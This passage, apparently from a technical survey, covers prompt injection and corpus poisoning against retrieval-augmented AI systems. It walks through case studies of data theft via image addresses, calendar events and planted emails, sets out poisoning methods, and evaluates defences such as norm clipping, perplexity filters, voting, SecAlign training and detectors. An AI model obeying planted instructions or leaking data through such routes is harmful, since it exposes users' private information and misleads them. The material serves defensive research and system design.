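These conditions explain why the same planted text can be harmless in one system and serious in another. Suppose a stranger posts a message on the router company's public forum, telling any system that reads it to collect available customer details and put them in the address of an image. A chatbot that searches only the forum and published manuals has no customer details to leak, even if it obeys. An internal assistant that also searches customer records, but displays its answers as plain text and has no other tools, may show the details to the employee who asked, but they stay inside the company. If that assistant's window loads images from any site,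 the stranger receives them.

| System | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebUI with the novels | None | Planted passages | None | Biased answers |
| Copilot for Word | Company reports | Planted file | None used | False figures |
| EchoLeak | Emails and files | Email from outside | Image address | Data theft |
| Gemini and the calendar | Private meetings | Invitation | New calendar event | Data theft |
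| Agents with the Enron mailbox | Private keys | Planted email | Python program | Data theft |

Whether data has a way out is the hardest condition for a company to check, because few people would think of a calendar event or an image preview as a means of sending data. The ReLeak attacks came more than a year after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, and each used a route that was still open. Blocking every route would stop the theft even if the model followed every planted instruction, so designers may prefer this to relying on the model.

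The conditions apply only to theft. In the Word attack, no information left the company, but a manager could have based decisions on figures that were half the real ones. An agent that can delete files or make payments can also do harm without access to secrets.

### What people plant on the public web

Researchers built all of the product attacks above. To find out what others are doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

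Many of the remaining cases were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or attempts to keep AI agents off a site. A small number aimed to steal data, and some contained commands to delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the starting number may have been very small. Google found few advanced attacks and no sign that attackers were using the published theft techniques at scale. Most of the injections appeared to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. The archive leaves out most social media, and a scan of public pages cannot count instructions in private email.

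The security company Forcepoint reached a more worrying conclusion the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten instructions planted on live sites, including one to pay \$5,000 through PayPal and one to reveal a secret key. Sewani takes the reuse of the same template on several sites as a sign of organised tools. But one of the ten asked for a poem about corn and another for repeated mentions of cows, which fits Google's description better. Sewani documents no case of an AI system obeying them.

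A larger study helps settle the disagreement about templates. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in a million. Cases from two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

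Reuse on this scale can happen without organised crime. Five of the ten most widespread templates appeared on only one or two sites, copied across many pages. Another appeared on 1,018 sites, which suggests a common source, but it contained only an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly. The most common template was a request for random numbers.

Site owners wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl cases themselves. Comments and other user posts, which a stranger would use to attack someone else's site, made up 1.8%.

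Most of these instructions would probably never reach a RAG system's model. About 70% of the cases were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, and 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. A program that stores only the page's text would discard these.

Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing real injections, in 5,200 trials, to measure how often the models obeyed them. When the models received the pages as plain text, they complied in at most 8% of trials, and the smaller models complied most often. When the pages kept their structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. RAG systems commonly convert pages to plain text, the riskier of the two formats, before indexing them.

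Some attempts are plainly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a hidden instruction telling any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an instruction has fooled a working review system. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the email security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Like EchoLeak, these attacks arrive by email, and criminals had sent them to real inboxes.

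## Keeping planted passages out of the results

A planted passage can't mislead the model or give it instructions if the retriever never returns it. Defences at this stage depend on some difference between planted and genuine passages, such as longer vectors, stranger wording or a less trustworthy author. They fail if the attacker can remove the difference and still get the passage retrieved. Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on defences and found that few had tested their defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and works around it.

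### Limiting the length of vectors

Because attacks on Contriever depend on very long passage vectors, Zhong and colleagues tried norm clipping, which shortens any passage vector longer than a limit $\alpha$ and leaves the others alone:

$$E_{\text{clip}}(p) = E_P(p)\times\min\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\lVert E_P(p)\rVert}\right)$$

Their paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make long vectors longer still.

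In the earlier example with two unrelated queries, the planted passage at (3, 3) scored 3 on both, and the genuine passage at (1, 0.1) scored 1 on its own query. The planted vector has a length of 4.24, so clipping it to a limit of 1.25 multiplies it by 0.295, giving (0.88, 0.88). The genuine vector has a length of 1.005, so clipping doesn't change it. The planted passage now scores 0.88 and ranks below the genuine one. With a limit of 1.5, the planted passage would score 1.06 and still rank above the genuine one.

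Zhong and colleagues tested several limits on Natural Questions with 50 adversarial passages in the corpus:

| Length limit | Attack success | Retrieval accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| All vectors the same length | 0.0% | 49.8% |

A limit of 1.75 on embedding length nearly eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Some loss is unavoidable because Contriever's learned score depends partly on this length. Genuine passages in the 2025 HotFlip reproduction had an average embedding length of 1.69, so the limit probably shortens many of their embeddings too.

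Zhong and colleagues did not rerun the attack with the limit on vector length in place. An attacker who knew the limit could stay within it and concentrate on the vector's direction, as attacks on cosine retrievers already do. Clipping doesn't help those retrievers because they ignore length. Attacks on them do poorly on general queries but well on narrow topics, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that unusual lengths may be a weaker signal when the attacker targets particular queries.

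Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that deletes long vectors instead of shortening them. They set the limit at the length of the longest vector from a genuine passage, so the filter removed no genuine passages from that corpus. It caught the ordinary GASLITE passages on Contriever-MS. When they added a penalty for vector length to the search that generates the attack passages, ten passages on one topic got past the filter and reached the top 10 for 9.6% of unseen queries, compared with 99.9% without a defence. Of the properties they tested, vector length was the hardest for an attacker to give up, at least on a retriever where the attack depends on it.

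### Filtering out unnatural text

Token-by-token optimisation tends to produce gibberish, which a language model can measure. Perplexity is the usual measure. If the model gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Natural text has lower perplexity than gibberish.

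Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score ten of their adversarial passages and a set of Wikipedia passages by average token probability, which ranks texts the same way perplexity does. The two groups' scores barely overlapped. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that a perplexity filter caught ordinary GASLITE passages. But when they changed GASLITE's search to favour fluency as well as similarity, every variant they tried on E5 kept most of its success after filtering.

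Chang and colleagues compared 100 of their planted texts with 100 genuine documents from the financial dataset FiQA. The planted texts had an average perplexity of 154.1, against 46.6 for the genuine ones. A simple change lowered the planted texts' average to 14.4, making them look more natural than the genuine documents, and the retriever still returned them. A filter could also reject unusually predictable text, but they did not test one.

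Some attacks produce more natural text. On Natural Questions, the passages that Li, Lupart and colleagues generated from document embeddings had an average perplexity of 231, compared with about 8,000 for HotFlip's. On Quora questions, where the genuine texts are short, a perplexity filter did poorly at separating the generated passages from the genuine ones.

Fluency filters are weakest against false statements, which need no optimised trigger. PoisonedRAG's payloads come from GPT-4 and its trigger can be the user's own question, so the whole passage reads naturally. In tests on that attack, any threshold that caught most planted passages also rejected a large share of genuine ones. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report the same problem for their DEJA documents, which make a system give vague answers. They measured detection with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted document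 has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.548 on Natural Questions and 0.760 on HotpotQA.

Even a filter with a modest false alarm rate can delete many genuine passages when it scans a whole corpus. If five passages were planted in the Natural Questions corpus of 2.68 million passages, a filter that caught all five but wrongly rejected 1% of genuine passages would delete about 26,800 genuine ones. Checking only the passages retrieved for each question does less harm, since the same filter would then remove about one genuine passage in every hundred retrieved.

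### Rewording the question or masking the passage

Rewording a question before the search only slightly weakens attacks that use passages tuned to its exact wording. In a test on PoisonedRAG, GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each target question. The success rate of attacks that used the plain question as the trigger fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. DEJA's documents still reached the context for more than 93% of paraphrased questions on every dataset.

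Chang and colleagues also tested their ten-token triggers on paraphrased questions. On eight of their 11 corpora, the retriever still returned the planted text in the top 5 for more than 90% of these questions. The rate fell most on the COVID-19 collection, to about 44%. When they included paraphrases in the trigger search and tested the new triggers on different paraphrases, the success rate returned to its original level or higher across the corpora.

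Paraphrasing the question fails because dense retrievers learn to give similar vectors to questions that mean the same thing, so a passage close to one wording is usually close to the others. A rewording different enough to keep the planted passage out of the results would probably lose the genuine ones too. The defence also adds a language model call for every question.

Token masking alters the passage instead, replacing some of its tokens with a placeholder to try to damage the trigger. Chang and colleagues masked ten random tokens in each planted text on FiQA, and the retriever still returned the text every time. If a text has 100 tokens and ten of them form the trigger, masking ten at random removes only one trigger token on average. Masking exactly the trigger's tokens reduced retrieval noticeably, but a defender doesn't know which ones they are. Many were ordinary words, most often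 "business".

That result suggests testing a passage by removing tokens from it. If a few tokens account for most of the passage's score, removing them should make the score drop sharply, while a genuine passage's score should fall more gradually. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) builds retrieval-stage defences on partitioning and masking, which Xu and colleagues describe as tests of a passage's sensitivity. A false statement on the same subject as the question would probably behave like a genuine passage in such a test.

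### Keyword search, hybrid search and rerankers

Keyword search stops broad attacks almost completely. Zhong and colleagues planted 50 passages optimised for Contriever, and BM25 retrieved them for 0% of queries. They also tried to attack BM25 directly by looking for the passage with the highest average score over a group of queries. This produced a single common word repeated, such as "what" 50 times, which BM25 also retrieved for 0% of queries.

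BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and unrelated questions share few of them. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain three rare words that appear in none of the others. A 50-token passage can hold at most 50 of those 3,000 words, so it can match at most 50 of the questions on a rare word, and only if it uses one word from each. In an embedding space, one passage can be close to many questions without containing their rare words.

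An attacker targeting one known question needs only that question's rare words, and can include them all by copying the question. A genuine article may use synonyms and miss some. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five texts for each of 623 questions about science and nutrition. Each text consisted of the question and an unrelated instruction. They tested BM25; LSA, an older semantic method that compresses word counts into 64 numbers; a hybrid of those two; and BGE-small, a modern dense retriever. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one planted text reached the top 10.

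| Search method | SciFact (scientific claims) | NFCorpus (nutrition) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| LSA | 100% | 82.4% |
| BM25 and LSA combined | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 100% | 98.8% |

Combining the methods gave no protection, because a copy of the question ranks high on both lists. A single planted text per question was nearly as effective against the hybrid, at 100% and 88.9%. Both corpora have only a few thousand documents, and the hybrid did not include a modern embedding model.

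An attacker can get a planted passage retrieved without knowing the whole question. Among SciFact claims with at least eight distinctive words, planted texts containing two of those words, chosen at random, reached the hybrid retriever's top 10 for 39.5% of claims. Texts containing four of the words, about 40% of the distinctive words in a claim, did so for 89.5%.

A system could reject any passage that repeats too much of the question. Sung and colleagues tried a rule that rejected passages containing at least 95% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, and it removed all the copied questions. But they had matched the rule to the attack, and stricter versions could sharply reduce search quality. For example, the nutrition questions have a median of two distinctive words, so the filter cannot distinguish a genuine article that uses both from a copied question.

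Hybrid search does better when the attacker has optimised for embeddings alone. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested attacks on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each attack planted two documents and succeeded only if both appeared in the top 5 results. Of 50 attacks, 19 (38%) succeeded against embedding search and none against hybrid search, whether the keyword score made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the total.

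Thornton then optimised the documents for keywords and embeddings together, and both documents reached the results in 20% to 44% of 25 trials, depending on the weighting. Those trials used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the joint attack may succeed less often against the full collection, where there is more competition.

Another of Thornton's experiments weakens the case for hybrid search. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both planted documents reached the top 5 in all 25 trials, with or without hybrid search. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice, but a user who asked the target question would still have received them.

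Chang and colleagues say they did not test their attack on hybrid search or rerankers, so their near-perfect retrieval rates apply only to embedding search. Their triggers often contain words from the question, which would help the planted passages rank under BM25, but a ten-token trigger may not contain enough of them. Hybrid search is still worth having because it forces an attacker to satisfy two scoring methods, and many systems already run it for better results.

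A reranker reads the question and one candidate passage together and scores the pair. Scoring a whole corpus this way takes too long, so the reranker only reorders a shortlist from the first search. A passage can't get a high score from a reranker just by having a vector near those of many questions, which should make it harder to attack many questions at once.

The evidence that reranking keeps planted passages out is thin and somewhat discouraging. Li, Lupart and colleagues took passages built to imitate documents for the retriever SimLM and tested them unchanged on other models. The passages almost always did better against a SimLM reranker than against DPR, an ordinary dense retriever. RankLLaMA, a reranker built on a large language model, was more resistant. Even a perfect reranker would measure relevance, not truth, so a fluent false answer could still score highly.

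Some systems use a reranking step called maximal marginal relevance, which lowers the score of passages that resemble ones it has already chosen. Sung and colleagues found that this step did not change the share of questions affected by a block of five similar planted texts. The method picks the most relevant passage before it considers similarity, so a planted text at the top of the list stays there.

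### Detectors that use other signals

Many newer detectors check how a passage relates to other passages. *CleanBase* (2026) uses the fact that planted documents for the same question tend to resemble each other. Filtering out exact duplicates left PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions at 97%, because GPT-4 writes each passage separately. Similarity in meaning is harder for an attacker to avoid, since the passages all support the same false answer.

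CleanBase's tests included attackers who paraphrased the planted documents or optimised them to be less alike. These changes helped more documents escape detection, but in most cases they also made the attacks less successful, even with no defence running. This kind of detector therefore has some value even when attackers evade it. It has little similarity to detect if the attacker plants only one passage per question, as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG do.

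*TriShieldRAG* applies three defences in sequence, and its tests show how misleading a non-adaptive result can be. Across 100 questions and four trials, the defences cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%. The paper attributes the whole reduction to the first defence, which relied on a surface feature of the usual attack texts. When the attacker left that feature out, the first defence blocked none of 500 planted documents. The attack then succeeded about as often with the remaining defences as without them, at 62% and 56% respectively on Natural Questions and 85% and 86% on HotpotQA. Leaving the feature out did lower the attack's success on Natural Questions, from the original 79%.

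A detector can also fail when planted text differs from what the designers expected. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), a language model wrote plausible passages that contradicted the evidence for a claim. RAGDefender, an existing filter with a reported detection rate of 94%, caught only 27% to 38% of them. The paper proposes a replacement, GLAD, which combines how well a passage's embedding fits with the others and how isolated its vocabulary is. *ProGRank* (2026) reranks passages using signals from the retriever instead of judging the text. It needs no extra training or language model, so it should take little compute to run.

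Thornton proposes monitoring how often each document appears for sensitive questions compared with ordinary ones:

$$\mathrm{QPD}(d) = \frac{\text{retrievals for sensitive queries}}{\text{retrievals for sensitive queries} + \text{retrievals for ordinary queries}}$$

One way to detect planted documents is to measure the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive questions. A document retrieved for nine sensitive questions and one ordinary question scores 0.9, which would be suspicious. Thornton found this a stronger signal across corpora than properties of the text, partly because words like "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but not in a security forum. However, a genuine guide to resetting an administrator's password might also be retrieved only for sensitive questions. The measure also needs a log of past queries, so a new planted document could reach several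 users before its score was reliable.

### Retraining the retriever

Developers can also train a retriever to rank adversarial passages low. Li, Lupart and colleagues generated one adversarial passage for each of 7,000 genuine question-and-passage pairs, then trained SimLM further with the adversarial passages as examples of irrelevant text. Their attack's success rate fell by 7.9% on average in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would become about 46%. Search quality did not suffer. They describe the small experiment as preliminary. A larger one might help more, but the retriever would be learning from one attack's output, and they did not test whether the resistance extends to other attacks.

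### Controlling what enters the corpus

Write permissions and records of origin don't depend on a passage's wording, so optimising its tokens doesn't help an attacker. Researchers have rarely studied them. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack papers begin by planting content, while only four of 56 defence papers focus on the corpus. Two of those four record or verify where passages came from, and the other two trace bad answers to the passages responsible.

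The router company could put its staff's articles and its customers' tickets in separate indexes, and search only the articles when answering customers' questions. A stranger's ticket with a fraudulent telephone number would then never reach another customer, but the answers would also lack any useful advice in the tickets. The loss could be much larger for an internal assistant, because excluding everything an outsider might have written, such as emails, meeting transcripts and support tickets, would leave it unable to answer many ordinary questions about customers and suppliers.

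A less drastic option is to keep outside text searchable but label it with its source and rank it accordingly. Xu and colleagues describe RA-RAG, which weights passages by the credibility of their source. This suits the public web, where a search service can't control who writes. An attacker would respond by posting on a reputable site that accepts contributions, such as Wikipedia. Permissions also do not stop an insider or someone with a stolen account.

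**Removing hidden text.** Software that prepares documents can delete text that readers cannot see. It has to do this before converting the document to plain text, because the conversion discards the colours, sizes and positions that show the text was hidden. Copilot for Word read Måløy's white-on-white instructions because the conversion had discarded their colour. Deleting hidden text does little harm, though it can also remove image descriptions and screen-reader labels, which are often useful. An attacker can get around it by writing the instructions in plain view, so it mainly stops attackers who need human readers not to notice them.

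Tracing a bad answer to the passage that caused it lets the operator delete that passage before it affects anyone else. Xu and colleagues describe two methods for doing this, *RAG-Forensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?*. Both work only if someone notices that an answer was wrong, which is unlikely with the vague answers that DEJA produces. Source labels can also mislead an investigator. In Måløy's test, Copilot corrupted the quarterly report, but any label based on authorship would have marked it as trusted. To trace the corruption to its original file, the company would have needed a record of every document Copilot used to write the report.

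## Limiting what retrieved text can do

Filters at the search stage miss some planted passages, so defenders also have to plan for those that reach the model. Answering from each passage separately, training the model and detecting attacks all aim to lower the chance that the model repeats or obeys a planted passage. Restricting the software around the model limits the damage if it does. These four defences differ most in what they can guarantee.

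| Defence | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers and voting | For some questions, no planted text can change the answer | Few planted passages, and enough genuine ones that agree |
| Training the model | None, only a lower measured success rate | Attacks resemble those in training |
| Detectors | None, only a measured detection rate | Attacks resemble those in training |
| Restricting the software | A forbidden action cannot happen, whatever the model reads | Someone has written a rule that forbids it |

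### Answering from each passage separately

*In RAG We Trust?* altered passages after retrieval so that they contained false statements, then measured how often an undefended model was fooled. Llama 3.1 8B was fooled in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passage, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

One planted passage can do so much harm because the model reads all the retrieved passages together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which asks the model the question once for each passage and combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer generated from it.

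**Counting votes.** Suppose a customer asks whether a red or an amber light means that the router has lost its connection. The system retrieves five passages and generates a separate answer from each. Four of the answers are "red" and one is "amber". An attacker who controls one passage can at worst change one vote from "red" to "amber", and "red" still wins 3 to 2.

With only four votes, split 3 to 1, the same attack produces a tie at 2 to 2. In general, if the leading answer has $a$ votes, the next has $b$, and the attacker controls $k'$ passages, the worst case is $a-k'$ against $b+k'$. The answer is certain to stand if

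$$a-b>2k'$$

Xiang and colleagues use a slightly more precise version. A planted passage can only push out the lowest-ranked genuine passage, so they remove the $k'$ lowest-ranked votes first and require a margin above $k'$ among the rest. In the 4-to-1 vote, the removed vote is at worst one for "red", which leaves 3 to 1. That margin of 2 is enough against one planted passage.

Their version can also certify some closer votes. Suppose "red" leads 3 to 1 and the fifth and lowest-ranked passage produced "I don't know", which the system ignores. The planted passage displaces the lowest-ranked one, so the worst result is 3 to 2. If the lowest-ranked passage had voted for "red", the planted passage could force a 2-to-2 tie.

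Voting works directly only when the possible answers are fixed in advance. In free text, "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then answers the question from those keywords, without seeing any passage.

For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least $\min(0.2n,\,3)$ of the $n$ answers that are not "I don't know". If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is two, so a keyword that comes only from a single planted passage is discarded. If only five do, the threshold falls to one and the planted keyword is kept alongside the genuine ones. The defence is therefore weakest when few passages address the question.

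A second method combines the answers as the model writes them. For each new token, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage on its own. No probability exceeds 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the totals are 6.1 for the leading token and 1.4 for the next, one planted passage cannot change the choice. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

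### What a certificate is worth

A certificate covers every text an attacker could write, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Xiang and colleagues computed certificates for 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and 50 biography requests. They used ten passages from Google Search per question and assumed that one could be malicious. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with majority voting for multiple choice and keywords for the rest. Question scores are the percentage answered correctly, and biography scores are a judge model's ratings out of 100.

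| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified against one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Recent news, short answers | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Actual attacks did less harm than the certified worst case. When Xiang and colleagues planted instructions among the short-answer news passages, RobustRAG still answered 64% of the questions correctly. The certified figure of 34% is a lower bound, so accuracy against the strongest possible attack lies between 34% and 64%. The same attack produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions without a defence and 12% with RobustRAG.

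The certificates also apply only to a test set, because computing them requires clean passages and the correct answers. The operator of a live system does not have the correct answers, and the top ten retrieved passages may already include a planted one.

RobustRAG was 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary RAG on one processor because the model answers several times. Long answers suffer because keeping only keywords discards most of the text. Reading passages in small groups recovers some quality but leaves fewer votes. For example, ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so one planted passage controls a quarter of the votes.

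No voting method can help when planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones. The certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted. Five is realistic, since PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question and usually gets nearly all of them retrieved. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of RobustRAG's keyword method against that attack, with five passages planted and five retrieved per question. A judge model found that the system endorsed the false answer for 71% of the HotpotQA questions on which it gave a clear verdict.

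On HotpotQA, even with only one planted passage, the defence removed the false answer from 15 replies but introduced it into 15 others, leaving the total at 60 out of 100. One likely reason is that HotpotQA questions require combining several documents, so a genuine passage read alone often can't answer them. Xiang and colleagues designed the defence for questions that one passage can answer. On Natural Questions, which suits it better, the number of false answers fell from 64 to 42.

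Newer attacks also defeat RobustRAG in some settings. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested five attacks that plant a single document, and two of them succeeded on 44% and 42% of HotpotQA questions against RobustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B. These results are consistent with the certificates, which cover only questions where the vote is lopsided enough.

### Keeping the passages that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to avoid the loss of quality by voting on which passages to keep. The model still answers from each passage separately. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages if two sets are equally large. The first model then writes a final answer from the full text of those passages.

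Suppose five passages are ranked 1 to 5, and passages 4 and 5 are planted. Both contradict the first three, but the checker misses passage 5's conflicts with passages 1 and 2. The two largest sets with no detected contradictions are then 1, 2 and 3, and 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first because passage 3 outranks passage 5. Preferring higher-ranked passages makes sense for web search, where years of work against spam have made high positions hard to fake. It helps less in a help desk's corpus, where a stranger can get a ticket ranked first by copying a user's question into it.

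With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 on biographies, compared with 81.0 for undefended RAG and 61.2 for RobustRAG. When Shen and colleagues planted an instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten passages, the undefended score fell to 9.8, while ReliabilityRAG scored 79.0.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely errs. Even then, the chance of excluding every malicious passage approaches certainty only as the number of passages grows. The defence may also miss malicious passages that don't contradict the genuine ones. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack's answer will conflict with the genuine passages because the attack has to push the answer somewhere they would not. But a planted ticket could give the same correct advice about lost connections as the genuine articles and add a fraudulent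 telephone number. If no other passage mentions a number, the ticket contradicts nothing and goes into the final prompt with the rest.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare embeddings instead of answers, which avoids running the model once per passage. Their system forms every possible subset of a given size from the retrieved passages and finds the subset that lies closest to more than half of the others. This works only if most subsets contain no planted passage. With $K$ retrieved passages, $\varepsilon$ of them planted, and subsets of size $n$, the condition is

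$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. With three, only 21 are clean, which falls short of the required majority. Comparing pairs therefore tolerates fewer planted passages than a simple vote would.

On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer for 1%. It guarantees a limit on how far poisoned passages can move the combined embedding, but this doesn't directly guarantee a correct final answer. The method targets false statements, not injected instructions.

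### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Adding a warning to the prompt is the easiest way to change a model's behaviour, but it can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong instructed Llama-3-8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of questions for which it endorsed the planted false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, according to their judge model. They do not explain the rise.

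Since 2024, models have been trained on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by trust. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) credit Wallace and colleagues with showing that training on examples of conflicting instructions made models better at resisting the less trusted source.

StruQ, from the same year, uses reserved tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and deletes any such tokens from the data so that a planted passage cannot imitate them. Developers train the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct response ignores it.

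*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the markers and the filter but changes the training. Each training example has three parts: an input $x$ that contains an injection, a desirable response $y_w$ to the user's instruction, and an undesirable response $y_l$ to the injected one. For the help desk, $x$ might be the customer's question about wifi along with a ticket that tells the model to recommend a certain brand. Then $y_w$ explains how to fix the connection and $y_l$ recommends the brand. The response to the user's instruction is always the desirable one, so developers can build the examples automatically from existing collections of instructions and responses, without anyone judging which response is better.

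The method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the quantity to reduce is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the desirable response and halves that of the undesirable one, the bracket becomes $\log 4$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. Ordinary training on good responses only raises the probability of $y_w$, while this objective also lowers the probability of $y_l$, the response the attacker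 wants.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking this kind of defence, reports that in early tests both StruQ and SecAlign reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to nearly 0%. SecAlign did the same for algorithmically optimised attacks, including GCG. In 2025, SecAlign's developers extended it to Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model meant for commercial use and for agents.

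None of this training teaches a model to doubt false statements, such as a fraudulent support number.

### Detecting attacks in the context

A detector inspects the retrieved text, or the model's reaction to it, and raises an alarm before an answer reaches the user. Its false-positive rate matters as much as the share of attacks it catches, because attacks are rare. If one question in 10,000 retrieves an injection, a detector that wrongly flags 2.6% of harmless cases would raise about 260 false alarms for every real attack.

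*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes nokast-secureRAG, published in October 2026. This language model has about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own computers. It reads the question and the retrieved text together because the same sentence can be harmless or malicious depending on the question. For example, an instruction to delete old files belongs in a disk manual but not in a news article.

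Rai trained the detector on examples that a larger model had written and another large model had checked. To test whether the detector uses context, Rai also built 120 pairs in which the same sentence appears once as legitimate documentation and once as an attack. The last column of the table shows how often each detector classified both halves of a pair correctly.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Both halves right |
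|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |

A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. Prompt-Guard catches nine in ten attacks but also flags more than two-thirds of harmless texts, many of them ordinary instructions in manuals. Rai's detector had an advantage in this comparison because the same model wrote its training and test examples. Most of its performance also came from the retrieved text alone. With the question hidden, it still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless cases.

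The detector caught only 0.7% of the 300 PoisonedRAG passages Rai gave it, while the same small model caught 14.3% before training. Rai treats this as a limit on the detector's purpose, because the passages make false statements but contain no instructions. A company worried about both injected instructions and false statements would need another defence for the latter. Each check also takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and Rai did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

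**Reading the model's activations.** *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of false statements in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The method records the activations for the last token of the prompt at every layer, both when planted text produced the attacker's answer and when genuine text produced the correct one. A small network learns from these recordings to place similar cases close together, and a new case is classified by its nearest labelled example.

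Across five language models and three datasets, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.0%, and reached 7.5% in another test with a different retriever. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted.

Tan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, and their results do not show what it recognises. The activations might reflect a conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge, or wording typical of machine-written passages. If the detector relies on the conflict, it could do much worse on a company's private files, where the model has no knowledge to contradict a lie. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through a paid service cannot run it.

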